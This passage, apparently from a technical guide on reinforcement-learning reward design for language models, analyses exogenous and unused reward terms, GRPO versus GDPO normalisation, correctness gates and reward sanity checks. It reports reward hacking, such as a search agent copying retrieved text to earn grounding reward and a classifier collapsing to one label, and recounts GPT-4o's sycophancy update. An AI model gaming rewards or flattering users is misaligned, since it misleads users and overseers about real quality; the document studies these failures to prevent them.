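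*STVG-R1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward term that was already satisfied before training. The model is given a video in which every object is numbered, and must identify which object a description refers to and when the event happens. The reward adds three scores with equal weight: the overlap between the predicted and true time intervals, 1 for the right object, and a format score of 1 for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Training without the format score produced nearly identical training curves. Zhang and colleagues explain that the base model already supported these tags, so it had little to learn from the format score.

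The format still has a use, because a program has to find the answer in the output. The result might also differ for a base model that hadn't already learned the tags. The comparison uses only training curves from one dataset, without final test scores, so it could miss a small effect.

### Rewards the policy cannot influence

Suppose the company adds a term for speed, measured as the time its search server takes to respond. Users care about speed, but the policy can't affect this delay, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

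Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mobile phone network. A controller adjusts the network's settings to keep the number of customers with poor service low, but that number also depends on where the customers are and what they are doing. They split the situation into an *exogenous* part $x$, which the agent's actions $a$ never affect, and an *endogenous* part $e$, which they can affect:

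$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e,x,a).$$

Here $e'$ and $x'$ are the values at the next step. Suppose the reward is also a sum, $r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e,x,a)$. With one step left, the exogenous reward is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. With two steps left, the next $x'$ has the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so the exogenous reward it can expect later is also the same for every action. Repeating this for any number of steps gives

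$$V(e,x) = V_{\text{exo}}(x) + V_{\text{end}}(e,x),$$

where $V$ is the most reward the agent can expect from that situation on. Only $V_{\text{end}}$ involves a choice, so a policy that is best for the endogenous reward is also best for the full reward. The agent may still need to see $x$. When the server is slow, for instance, the best policy might search less.

The exogenous reward does make learning noisier. Dietterich and colleagues measure this by the number of attempts $N$ needed to estimate a policy's average return to within $\epsilon$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of missing by more. It is enough that

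$$N \ge \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{return})}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the model answers half of its questions correctly, so correctness has a variance of 0.25, and the company wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95% certainty. The formula gives 0.25 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 500 attempts. If the reward also includes a score for the server's speed, independent of correctness and with a variance of 0.75, the total variance is 1 and the formula gives 2,000 attempts. The formula is a cautious bound, so a normal approximation gives lower numbers, about 96 and 384, but the speed term quadruples the attempts needed under both methods.

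Removing an exogenous reward doesn't always reduce the noise. It lowers the bound only when

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{exogenous}) > -2\operatorname{Cov}(\text{exogenous},\text{endogenous}).$$

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. The model can't control whether it receives a bonus of 0.8 for being asked a hard question, but the bonus raises the average reward on hard questions to 0.9, the same as on easy ones. The variance of the total reward falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the number of attempts falls from 500 to 180. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise for the same reason.

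Under GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the speed term completely if the server's load is the same for all rollouts on a prompt. If the load varies among those rollouts, the term stays in the advantages. With the variances above, the standard deviation of the total reward doubles, so the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers shrinks from about 2 to about 1. The company would then need roughly four times as many rollouts for the same signal-to-noise ratio.

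To find exogenous variables in recorded data, Dietterich and colleagues look for parts of the situation where knowing the agent's action doesn't help predict the next value. They found that removing exogenous rewards gave large speedups in some problems and none in others. An auditor of a language model can start with a simpler test by replaying and scoring the same saved rollout several times. If the term varies as much between replays as between different rollouts, it is mostly measuring something other than the policy.

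### Cross-references and stated confidence

Sun and colleagues reward four things with a weight of 0.25 each: a correct answer, the required tags in the right order, references in the reasoning to the three earlier sections, and a well-judged confidence score. The model states its confidence from 0 to 10. If $p$ is that number divided by 10 and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence term pays

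$$1 - (p - c)^2,$$

minus 1 if the score is missing. A correct answer with a confidence of 9 earns 0.99 on this term, and a wrong one earns 0.19. Unlike the company's term, this one rewards a number that would be worth showing to a user.

The reference term is cruder. It adds a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the reasoning. If the code follows the printed formula, the word "explanation" would count as "plan", because it contains those four letters.

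The team retrained the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, first without the reference term and then without the confidence term. They also repeated the full-reward training three times to see how much results vary by chance. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Measure | Benchmark | Full reward | Without references | Without confidence | Three repeats, full reward |
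|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 to 29.0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 25.5 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 23.4 to 27.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 81.1 to 81.7 |
| | GSM8K | 84.1 | 81.5 | 82.4 | 74.5 to 83.0 |
| Calibration error | AIME 2024 | 0.305 | 0.313 | 0.116 | 0.203 to 0.410 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 0.279 | 0.400 | 0.140 | 0.234 to 0.399 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.082 to 0.120 |
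| | GSM8K | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.141 to 0.205 |

The accuracy figures are too noisy to support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the terms work best together. On every benchmark, accuracy varied more among the four runs with the full reward than it changed from removing either term.

On three of the four benchmarks, the model trained without the confidence term was better calibrated than all four models trained with it, and on MATH-500 it was worse than all four. It still stated a confidence in at least 99.5% of its answers, presumably because the supervised examples before reinforcement learning had taught it to. Only one run left out the term, so the calibration differences could be luck, but they are hardly evidence that the term improves calibration.

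Reinforcement learning produced more cross-references. On GSM8K, the share of the small model's solutions that referred to the "understanding" section rose from 28% to almost 100%. Another language model judged that 92% to 98% of references drew on the content of the cited section, so they are mostly not empty phrases. But that doesn't mean they are useful. Their most obvious user is a person checking the solution, and removing the term that rewards them barely changed readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's solutions to those of a plainly trained baseline 72% of the time with the term and 70% without it, while the repeats ranged from 70% to 77%.

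People could therefore plausibly use the cross-references, but no benefit has been demonstrated. One could test this directly by giving people solutions with and without cross-references and comparing how many errors people catch in each.

### A faithfulness reward that lowered the scores

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained small models to analyse scientific arguments, for example by picking out the sentences in a grant abstract that make a testable claim. Their reward has terms for the answer, the format, and how much of the reasoning comes from the source text. A fourth term, for *faithfulness*, checks that the reasoning is consistent and supports the answer. To score it, they use a program that judges whether one text follows from another.

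Removing the faithfulness term from a 1-billion-parameter model's training raised its accuracy at detecting claims from 84.75% to 99%. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the term anyway because they suspect that the model exploits weaknesses in the metrics without it. Citing earlier research, they also argue that the term reduces logical errors and keeps the reasoning consistent with the answer.

Their suspicion is almost certainly right for a different task, deciding whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. Without the term, accuracy rose from 71% to 99.5%, but the F1 score, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, fell from 43.2 to 33.25. A model that always answers "irrelevant" would get both of these scores if 99.5% of the test sentences were irrelevant, because its F1 score would be 99.75 for that label and 0 for the other two, which averages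 to 33.25.

The claim detection result is harder to dismiss because the F1 score also rose, from 82.5 to 95.4. But the run with all the terms may just have gone badly. In another of their experiments, a model of the same size reached 93.5% after supervised training and 95.5% after reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning run used the same reward, removing the faithfulness term gained about 3.5 points rather than 14.

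The argument for keeping the term is about oversight, so a loss of accuracy doesn't refute it. But the ablation doesn't support it either, because it compares task scores instead of counting logical errors. The term also doesn't measure whether the reasoning led to the answer, so a model that chose its answer first and then wrote a matching justification would score well. The supervised training encouraged this, because the teacher model that wrote the example reasoning saw the correct answers and had to justify them. Keeping the term is a reasonable precaution if someone will read the reasoning, but its benefit is so far an assumption.

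### Paying for readable reasoning

DeepSeek-AI faced the same trade-off in 2025 with its term for reasoning in a single language, which it kept even though the term slightly reduced performance. That decision has a clearer basis than the one about faithfulness, because the term measures something close to what the readers wanted and the team knew how much performance it lost.

The same term would reward something nothing uses if the product hid the reasoning and its developers never inspected it. An auditor therefore can't classify a term from the reward code alone and has to repeat the test when the product changes.

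### What an unused term costs

A reward term that nothing uses reduces the share of the advantage that comes from the terms that matter, especially when all attempts at a problem get the same correctness score. Such ties could be common in the training that used the reference term. Sun and colleagues chose 1,400 of their 2,000 training problems because a larger model had failed them, and sampled four attempts at each problem. If a model had an independent 10% chance of solving such a problem on each attempt, it would fail all four attempts 66% of the time. Correctness would then contribute nothing to the update, which would come entirely from the terms for tags, references and confidence.

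These shares follow from the formula for the advantage, but finding out whether they reduce accuracy takes an experiment, and the evidence is mixed. Ablating the reference term produced no clear loss or gain, and the large difference in claim detection comes from a term that may have a use.

An unused term also adds variance. Dietterich and colleagues proved this for exogenous rewards, under the covariance condition given above, and measured it in control problems. The argument is weaker for an unused term that the policy can satisfy, because the variance mostly disappears once the policy has learned to satisfy it, whereas an exogenous term keeps adding noise until someone removes it.

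An unused term can also produce side behaviours that a table of accuracies may not show. OpenAI's goblins are the best documented example of a habit spreading beyond the prompts where its reward applied, but that reward was used to shape a personality that users could choose. The goblin case therefore didn't measure the effect of an unused term, and the claim that one would do the same is an inference from how training works.

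### The case for keeping one

The simplest argument for keeping an unused term is that someone may need the output later, and retraining takes a long time. A single reinforcement learning run for the smallest *ReFIne* model took about two days. This argument works for a term that rewards a confidence score for matching the model's accuracy, because the company could start showing the score to users at any time. It doesn't work for a term that rewards any number, because the company would have to retrain the model before the score was informative.

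Another argument is that the auditor may have missed a person or program that uses the output. A safety team might read a field the product team has forgotten, and the overwriting test will miss a monitor that runs only once a month. So it makes sense to announce the removal and wait before retraining.

There is a stronger reason to keep a term that every rollout already satisfies. It does no harm while the scores are equal, and if some rollouts start to omit a tag that the parser needs, the term will lower their reward.

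None of this saves the company's confidence term. The company should remove it, then check that accuracy and the format hold up without it.

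## How terms interfere with each other and destabilise training

A reward function can fail even when every output it rewards is useful to someone. All the terms feed into one update, so each affects what the policy learns from the others. The policy may score higher on an easy term by doing worse on a hard one. The total reward may not show which terms a rollout satisfied. Adding a term may also weaken the effect of an older one that was suppressing an unwanted behaviour.

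### An easy term can replace a hard one

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes how this happened to a search agent with a five-term reward. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Its reward was

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_m\,m.$$

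Here $F_1$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 0.67, because it contains the whole reference but only half of its words are in the reference. The grounding score $g$ rewards answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The terms $c$, $d$ and $m$ penalise the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls, respectively.

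Verma also measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference, on questions outside the training data.

| Training step | Training reward | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Outputs grew until they hit the length limit |
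| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but his table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The second collapse makes it unlikely that the original length limit was the main problem.

A weighted sum can give worse answers a higher reward because the side terms count whether or not the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grounding has a weight of 0.3 and each search subtracts 0.05. Policy A averages 0.40 on F1 and 0.50 on grounding with two searches per question, so its reward is 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45. Policy B averages 0.33 on F1 and 0.88 on grounding with one search, so its reward is 0.33 + 0.264 − 0.05 = 0.544. Training favours policy B even though its answers are worse.

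The real agent may have done something similar. Verma writes that it learned to search a lot, but his table shows only about one search per question at step 1,000. The agent seems more likely to have searched once and copied from what it found, which would earn the grounding reward and keep the search penalty low. This would do the most harm on questions that need several searches. Copying could also lower exact match without making more answers wrong, because a copied phrase is often longer than the reference. In a sample log entry from the book, an answer that correctly names Ouagadougou as Burkina Faso's capital gets 0 for exact match and 0.31 for F1.

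The fall in exact match might also be partly due to chance. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions from each dataset. If the two averages come from samples of that size on six datasets, they differ by only about 1.7 standard errors. The later collapse is much harder to explain by chance.

Changing the weights can sometimes fix the problem. Verma argues that it can't, because some combination of side terms will always give reward without correctness, but in the invented example, cutting the side weights to a tenth would put the careful policy ahead of the lazy one, at 0.405 to about 0.351. Small weights don't help when every answer to a question has an F1 of zero, because group normalisation then lets the side terms determine the whole advantage.

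Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, found that lowering a reward term's weight can have little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and the effect became clear only at 0.25. In a smaller model trained with equal weights, the length score was near its maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell.

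Training on correctness alone can also fail. When Verma trained his agent on F1 alone, it made many redundant searches and collapsed, and he stopped the run at about step 600. He suggests that combining several different terms is more robust because some of them still vary when F1 doesn't. This is plausible, but the extra variation doesn't necessarily help the policy learn anything useful.

Verma's later comparisons make the first collapse harder to explain. A run with the plain weighted sum did not collapse, although its performance declined. That run seems to have used Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates on tokens the policy is rapidly becoming too certain about. The weighted sum may therefore have caused the loss of accuracy without being enough to cause the collapse. Removing the side terms one at a time might have helped settle this, but he didn't finish those runs. All of this is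 small-scale work by one author and has not been peer reviewed.

### Correctness gates

Verma's remedy was a *gate*, a rule that lets the side terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_m\,m\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The table shows how much of a 0.30 grounding bonus an answer would receive.

| F1 | Gate, F1 × σ(F1) | Payment from a 0.30 bonus |
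|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.093 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.219 |

If every answer had its policy's average scores, the gate would reverse the ranking in the invented example. The careful policy would receive a reward of about 0.41 and the lazy one about 0.37. Copying from passages can still increase the reward, but by much less when the answer is poor.

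Verma prefers a smooth gate to one that jumps from 0 to 1, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable here, because the update multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probability by an advantage and never differentiates the reward. A smooth gate does have the advantage of distinguishing between partly correct answers, but most of that distinction comes from multiplying by F1, since the sigmoid rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 over the whole range of F1.

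The formula also puts the penalties inside the gate, so they don't affect an answer with an F1 of zero. Its reward is zero whether the model searched once or twenty times, and even if some calls were malformed. A perfect answer is still penalised, and if its side terms add up to less than about −1.37, it gets a lower reward than a completely wrong answer.

Some penalties should therefore stay outside the gate. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma applies the rewards for valid tool calls and safety, and a penalty for repeating an action, even when the task fails. The question-answering company should do the same with its banned-source penalty, because citing a banned source is harmful even in a wrong answer.

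If the company gates its format term, format no longer drives the update when all eight answers to a question are wrong, but it still can when all eight are right. The gate is then open for every answer, so a single one that doesn't parse still gets an advantage of −√7.

Gating fails when the policy almost never succeeds. If every rollout has an F1 of zero, every gated side term is zero too, and the group produces no update. An ungated reward could at least teach the agent to make valid searches. Verma recommends starting with supervised training, using easier tasks, or giving partial credit. Another option is to open the gate for verified progress, such as a web form that contains the correct values. A click on the form isn't enough, since an agent can click without making progress.

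Liu and colleagues tested a hard gate that applied the length reward only to correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, the gate raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths benchmark, from 50.2% to 53.3%. Average accuracy across their five benchmarks stayed at 68.3%, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. The rise was largest on AIME, from 2.1% to 29.2%. This fits how the gate works, since the model got about half of the AIME problems wrong and a gated length reward has no effect on wrong answers.

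### Different combinations can get the same advantage

In that experiment, a short wrong answer and a long right answer both earned one point when there was no gate. Group normalisation can also hide differences between rollouts whose totals differ.

Suppose a group has two rollouts and the reward adds two terms, correctness and length, each worth 0 or 1. If the first rollout satisfies neither term and the second satisfies one, their totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by $G-1$) is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the second rollout satisfies both terms instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

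GDPO normalises each term separately before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

A term that has the same value in every rollout contributes zero. GDPO then normalises these advantages again over the whole batch, so that adding terms doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out this step.

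| First rollout satisfies | Second rollout satisfies | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | Correctness | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither term | Both terms | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Correctness | Both terms | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Correctness | Length | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, both terms favour the second rollout, and GDPO counts both. GRPO still ranks the two rollouts correctly, but it loses the information that they differ more on this prompt than on the one in the first row.

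GDPO doesn't help in the last row, where one rollout is right but too long and the other is short but wrong. With equal weights, the two normalised terms cancel. The same happens in a three-rollout example that Liu and colleagues use to support GDPO. The scores are 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1. The two sets of advantages are exact opposites and sum to zero, so the paper's statement that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here holds only for each term separately.

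In a larger group, separate normalisation can distinguish a right but long answer from a short but wrong one, based on how rare each success is. Suppose one of eight answers is right but too long, three are short but wrong, and four are both wrong and too long. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $G$, GRPO gives the first four answers +1 each. GDPO gives the right answer +1.87 and each short wrong answer +0.91, because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. If three answers were right but too long and only one was short but wrong, GDPO would give +0.91 to each right answer and +1.87 to the wrong one. The ranking depends on which success is rarer rather than which matters more to the designer. A single success on a rarely satisfied term can therefore receive an especially large advantage.

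GDPO applies the weights after normalising each term, so a small weight stays small. If all eight of the company's answers are wrong and half of them parse, a format weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1 before the batch step, whereas GRPO gives ±1. If 60% of prompts are tied on correctness and the rest each have half their answers correct, format supplies about 2.4% of the pooled variance under GDPO, the same share as when the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

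### How well GDPO works

The most direct comparison comes from a tool-calling task, on which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3 and depended on whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs. The format score was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over five training runs for each method.

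| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO scored 2.6 percentage points higher than GRPO on accuracy and 4.3 points higher on format. These are averages, given without the variation in final scores between runs, so it's hard to tell how reliable the gains are. The gains were smaller on a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

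The 0% is an average, so all five runs without dividing by the standard deviation must have failed to learn the format. This weakens the case for dropping the division, which otherwise looked like the better default for rewards with small secondary terms. The ranges of the two scores may explain the failure. When the responses in a group tie on correctness and split evenly on format, the undivided advantages are ±0.5. When they split evenly between the lowest and highest correctness scores, every advantage is at least 2.25 in size, whatever the format scores. Groups whose responses differed only in format therefore had much less influence on training than they would under GRPO. A larger format weight might have solved the problem, and anyone who drops the division should check that the weights suit the raw scales of the terms.

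On maths problems, GDPO helped the smallest model most. That model's AIME accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's continued to rise. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. Fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit in all fifteen. Liu and colleagues' description of GDPO as consistently better fits the length results but overstates the accuracy results.

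On programming problems with a three-term reward, models trained with GDPO and GRPO had test pass rates within 0.7 percentage points of each other on each of four benchmarks. The GDPO models produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four. These results come from GDPO's inventors, Liu and colleagues, though they also presented the work at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

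Like the NVIDIA method, Verma's Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization normalises each term separately within a group, though he distinguishes the two. He tried four versions on his search agent, and none did better than his gated reward with Clip-Cov. The first used the five terms directly and failed. The second used terms for search strategy and was unstable or crashed. The third had learned nothing when it ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

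These failures are a reason for caution about separate normalisation in search agents, but they aren't a clean test of GDPO. The versions changed the terms as well as the normalisation, two of them had technical failures, and the task was different from any that Liu and colleagues used.

Verma blames correlation between the terms, arguing that F1, grounding and cost rise together, so normalising them separately produces contradictory updates. This is true of F1 and cost, because cost is a penalty, but F1 and grounding are both rewards, so they reinforce each other when they rise together. If more searching always raised F1 and cost by the same number of standard deviations, the two would cancel at equal weights, and the agent would have no reason to search more.

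His other explanation is that separate normalisation reduces the influence of correctness. Five uncorrelated terms with equal weights would each supply 20% of the variance in the combined advantage, even if F1 supplied most of it before. This is a risk, but giving F1 a larger weight can offset it, so the failed runs don't show that separate normalisation can't work with correlated terms.

The translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues provides some independent support for separate normalisation. It didn't include GDPO's final batch step, so it supports the general idea more than the exact method.

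### A new term can weaken an old restraint

The best-known case of dilution is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

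The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. To see how such changes can combine badly, suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. Adding the ratings with a weight of 0.3 reduces the candid answer's lead to 0.05. A second change, made alone, reduces the lead from 0.2 to 0.1. The candid answer stays ahead after either change, but with both, its lead is 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.05, so training favours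 flattery.

Group normalisation can also weaken a restraint when the new term is unrelated to flattery. If the new term is uncorrelated with the primary reward and has the same variance, the standard deviation of the total rises by a factor of √2. The primary reward then has only 71% of its previous effect on each advantage. Candid answers still score higher on average, but the signal favouring them is weaker relative to other influences on the model, such as examples in supervised training. OpenAI doesn't describe its normalisation, so it isn't clear whether this happened in GPT-4o.

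Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The user trials could also have favoured the new model because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model trained to earn those ratings would probably do well on them, so they were no longer an independent check.

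The thumbs signal probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have caused the problem alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no run that removed only this signal. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. The case is still a strong reason to test all the changes together, and to measure the behaviour that an existing term is supposed to restrain.

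### What each way of combining terms assumes

Weighted sums, gates and separate normalisation make different assumptions about what the designer wants.

| Method | What it assumes | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A large enough gain on one term makes up for a loss on another, and the weights set the right exchange rate | An easy side term can make up for a worse answer |
| Gate | The side behaviour has no value unless the main goal succeeds, and the policy sometimes succeeds | Success is too rare, or the side behaviour matters in failed attempts too |
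| Separate normalisation | On every prompt, one standard deviation of improvement in a term is worth that term's weight | A term's variation is mostly noise, or a rare success isn't important |

Noise is a particular problem for separate normalisation. Suppose a grader scores eight equally good answers, and the scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the raw scores were added to the correctness reward, those errors would hardly matter in a group with both right and wrong answers. Normalising each term separately would give the errors the same variance as correctness before any weights are applied.

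These methods can work together. Gating the length reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% under GDPO but didn't change it under GRPO, possibly because a gated length score partly repeats the correctness score. If only one of sixteen answers is right and it is also short, the two terms give identical scores. GDPO adds their normalised scores and doubles that answer's advantage, while GRPO's division cancels the extra point. The combination may therefore work partly by giving correctness more weight on hard problems. Liu and colleagues didn't test this separately, but training with a larger correctness weight and no gate would help show whether the gate itself matters.

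A weighted sum is right when the designer would accept less of one thing for more of another. A gate suits a quality that has value only in a successful attempt. Normalising each term separately is most useful when the terms have very different scales and the weights are hard to set by hand, but it works only if each term's variation is meaningful.

The company can use two of these methods in the same reward. A wrong answer that parses is no more useful to it than one that doesn't, so it can put the format term inside a correctness gate. It should simply subtract the banned-source penalty, which gives

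$$R = r_{\text{corr}}\,(1 + 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}}) - r_{\text{ban}}.$$

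## Checking the reward before training

The question-answering company can test its revised reward before training on it. The tests need only the written reward and a fixed set of examples, and most take minutes. They can reveal a flaw before the company wastes a training run, but they don't guarantee good behaviour, because a policy in training soon writes answers unlike the examples.

### Eight sanity checks

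Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight checks and applied them to the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the rewards closely and wrote to the designers for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving rewards |
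|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Payment for behaviour that should help, instead of for outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the best | 13 of 19 publications used shaping. Of the ten studied closely, 8 did, and none discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | Two examples that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
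| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in a trained policy that the reward pays for | Nothing catastrophic, but one racing agent always kept to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome people care about that no term measures | No count |
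| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights that the designer adjusted until the trained agent looked right | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication that omits the reward's details, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions that end an attempt | 9 of 10 |

Checks 2 and 3 cover nine rewards because a crash seems to be impossible in the tenth task. Check 4 needs a trained policy, so an auditor can apply it before training only by using an earlier model.

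The preference check is the easiest to run. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car that drives halfway along a one-kilometre route and then crashes earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The crash also ends the attempt, so the car loses the 500 points it could have earned on the rest of the route, but it still scores higher than the parked car.

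### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still give driving the higher expected reward when crashes are far too frequent. Knox and colleagues measure how many crashes a reward function allows by calculating an *indifference point*, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward.

One of their examples is a reward for crossing an intersection. It pays 1 for reaching the other side, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. They assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, that a crash happens halfway, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit. The totals are

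$$\text{success: } 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad \text{crash: } -10 - 0.1 = -10.1, \qquad \text{parked: } -1.$$

If a fraction $p$ of trips succeed, driving and parking score the same when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

That is about 5.06 successful trips per crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives 5.56 trips of 20 metres, or about 110 metres. A car that averages more than this between crashes therefore gets more reward for driving than for parking.

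The result also depends on the time limit, not just the collision penalty. At intersections with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, so a parked car would lose 3 points instead of 1. With the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 47 metres. A longer time limit therefore lets a car crash more often and still score higher than a parked one.

The most cautious of the nine rewards had a threshold of about one kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 go about 2,000 times as far between crashes. (Anyone repeating the calculation for this reward should know that the printed crash total, −515.71, is what the formula gives for a collision at zero speed. At the car's average speed it gives about −2,342, and this is the value that produces the published threshold.)

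For the intersection reward to require 2,000 kilometres between crashes, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. Knox and colleagues accept that a policy trained from scratch with such a penalty could learn never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second suggestion means keeping two rewards, one that represents what the designer wants and one that changes to help the policy learn. This seems right, because otherwise the only record of how bad a crash is would be a weight chosen to get training started.

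The same calculation shows how the company's revised reward trades right answers against banned citations. A right answer that parses adds 1.1 and a banned citation subtracts 1, so ten more right answers offset eleven more banned citations. The company may find that acceptable, but it should make that choice deliberately.

### Missing and redundant terms

Checks 5 and 6 compare the list of terms with a list of outcomes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications on driving whose rewards have no term for passenger comfort. Training a car on such a reward doesn't discourage jerky driving unless jerkiness affects something else the reward measures.

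Two terms are redundant when they measure the same outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalise damage to the car, so the designer may be counting it twice without realising. The designer can't drop either term, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. The solution is to remove damage to the car from the collision penalty and leave it in the repair penalty.

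The company could easily make this mistake. Suppose its parser rejects answers without a citation, and a colleague adds a separate bonus of 0.1 for including one. A right answer with no citation now loses 0.2, unintentionally twice the 0.1 that a right answer loses for any other formatting error.

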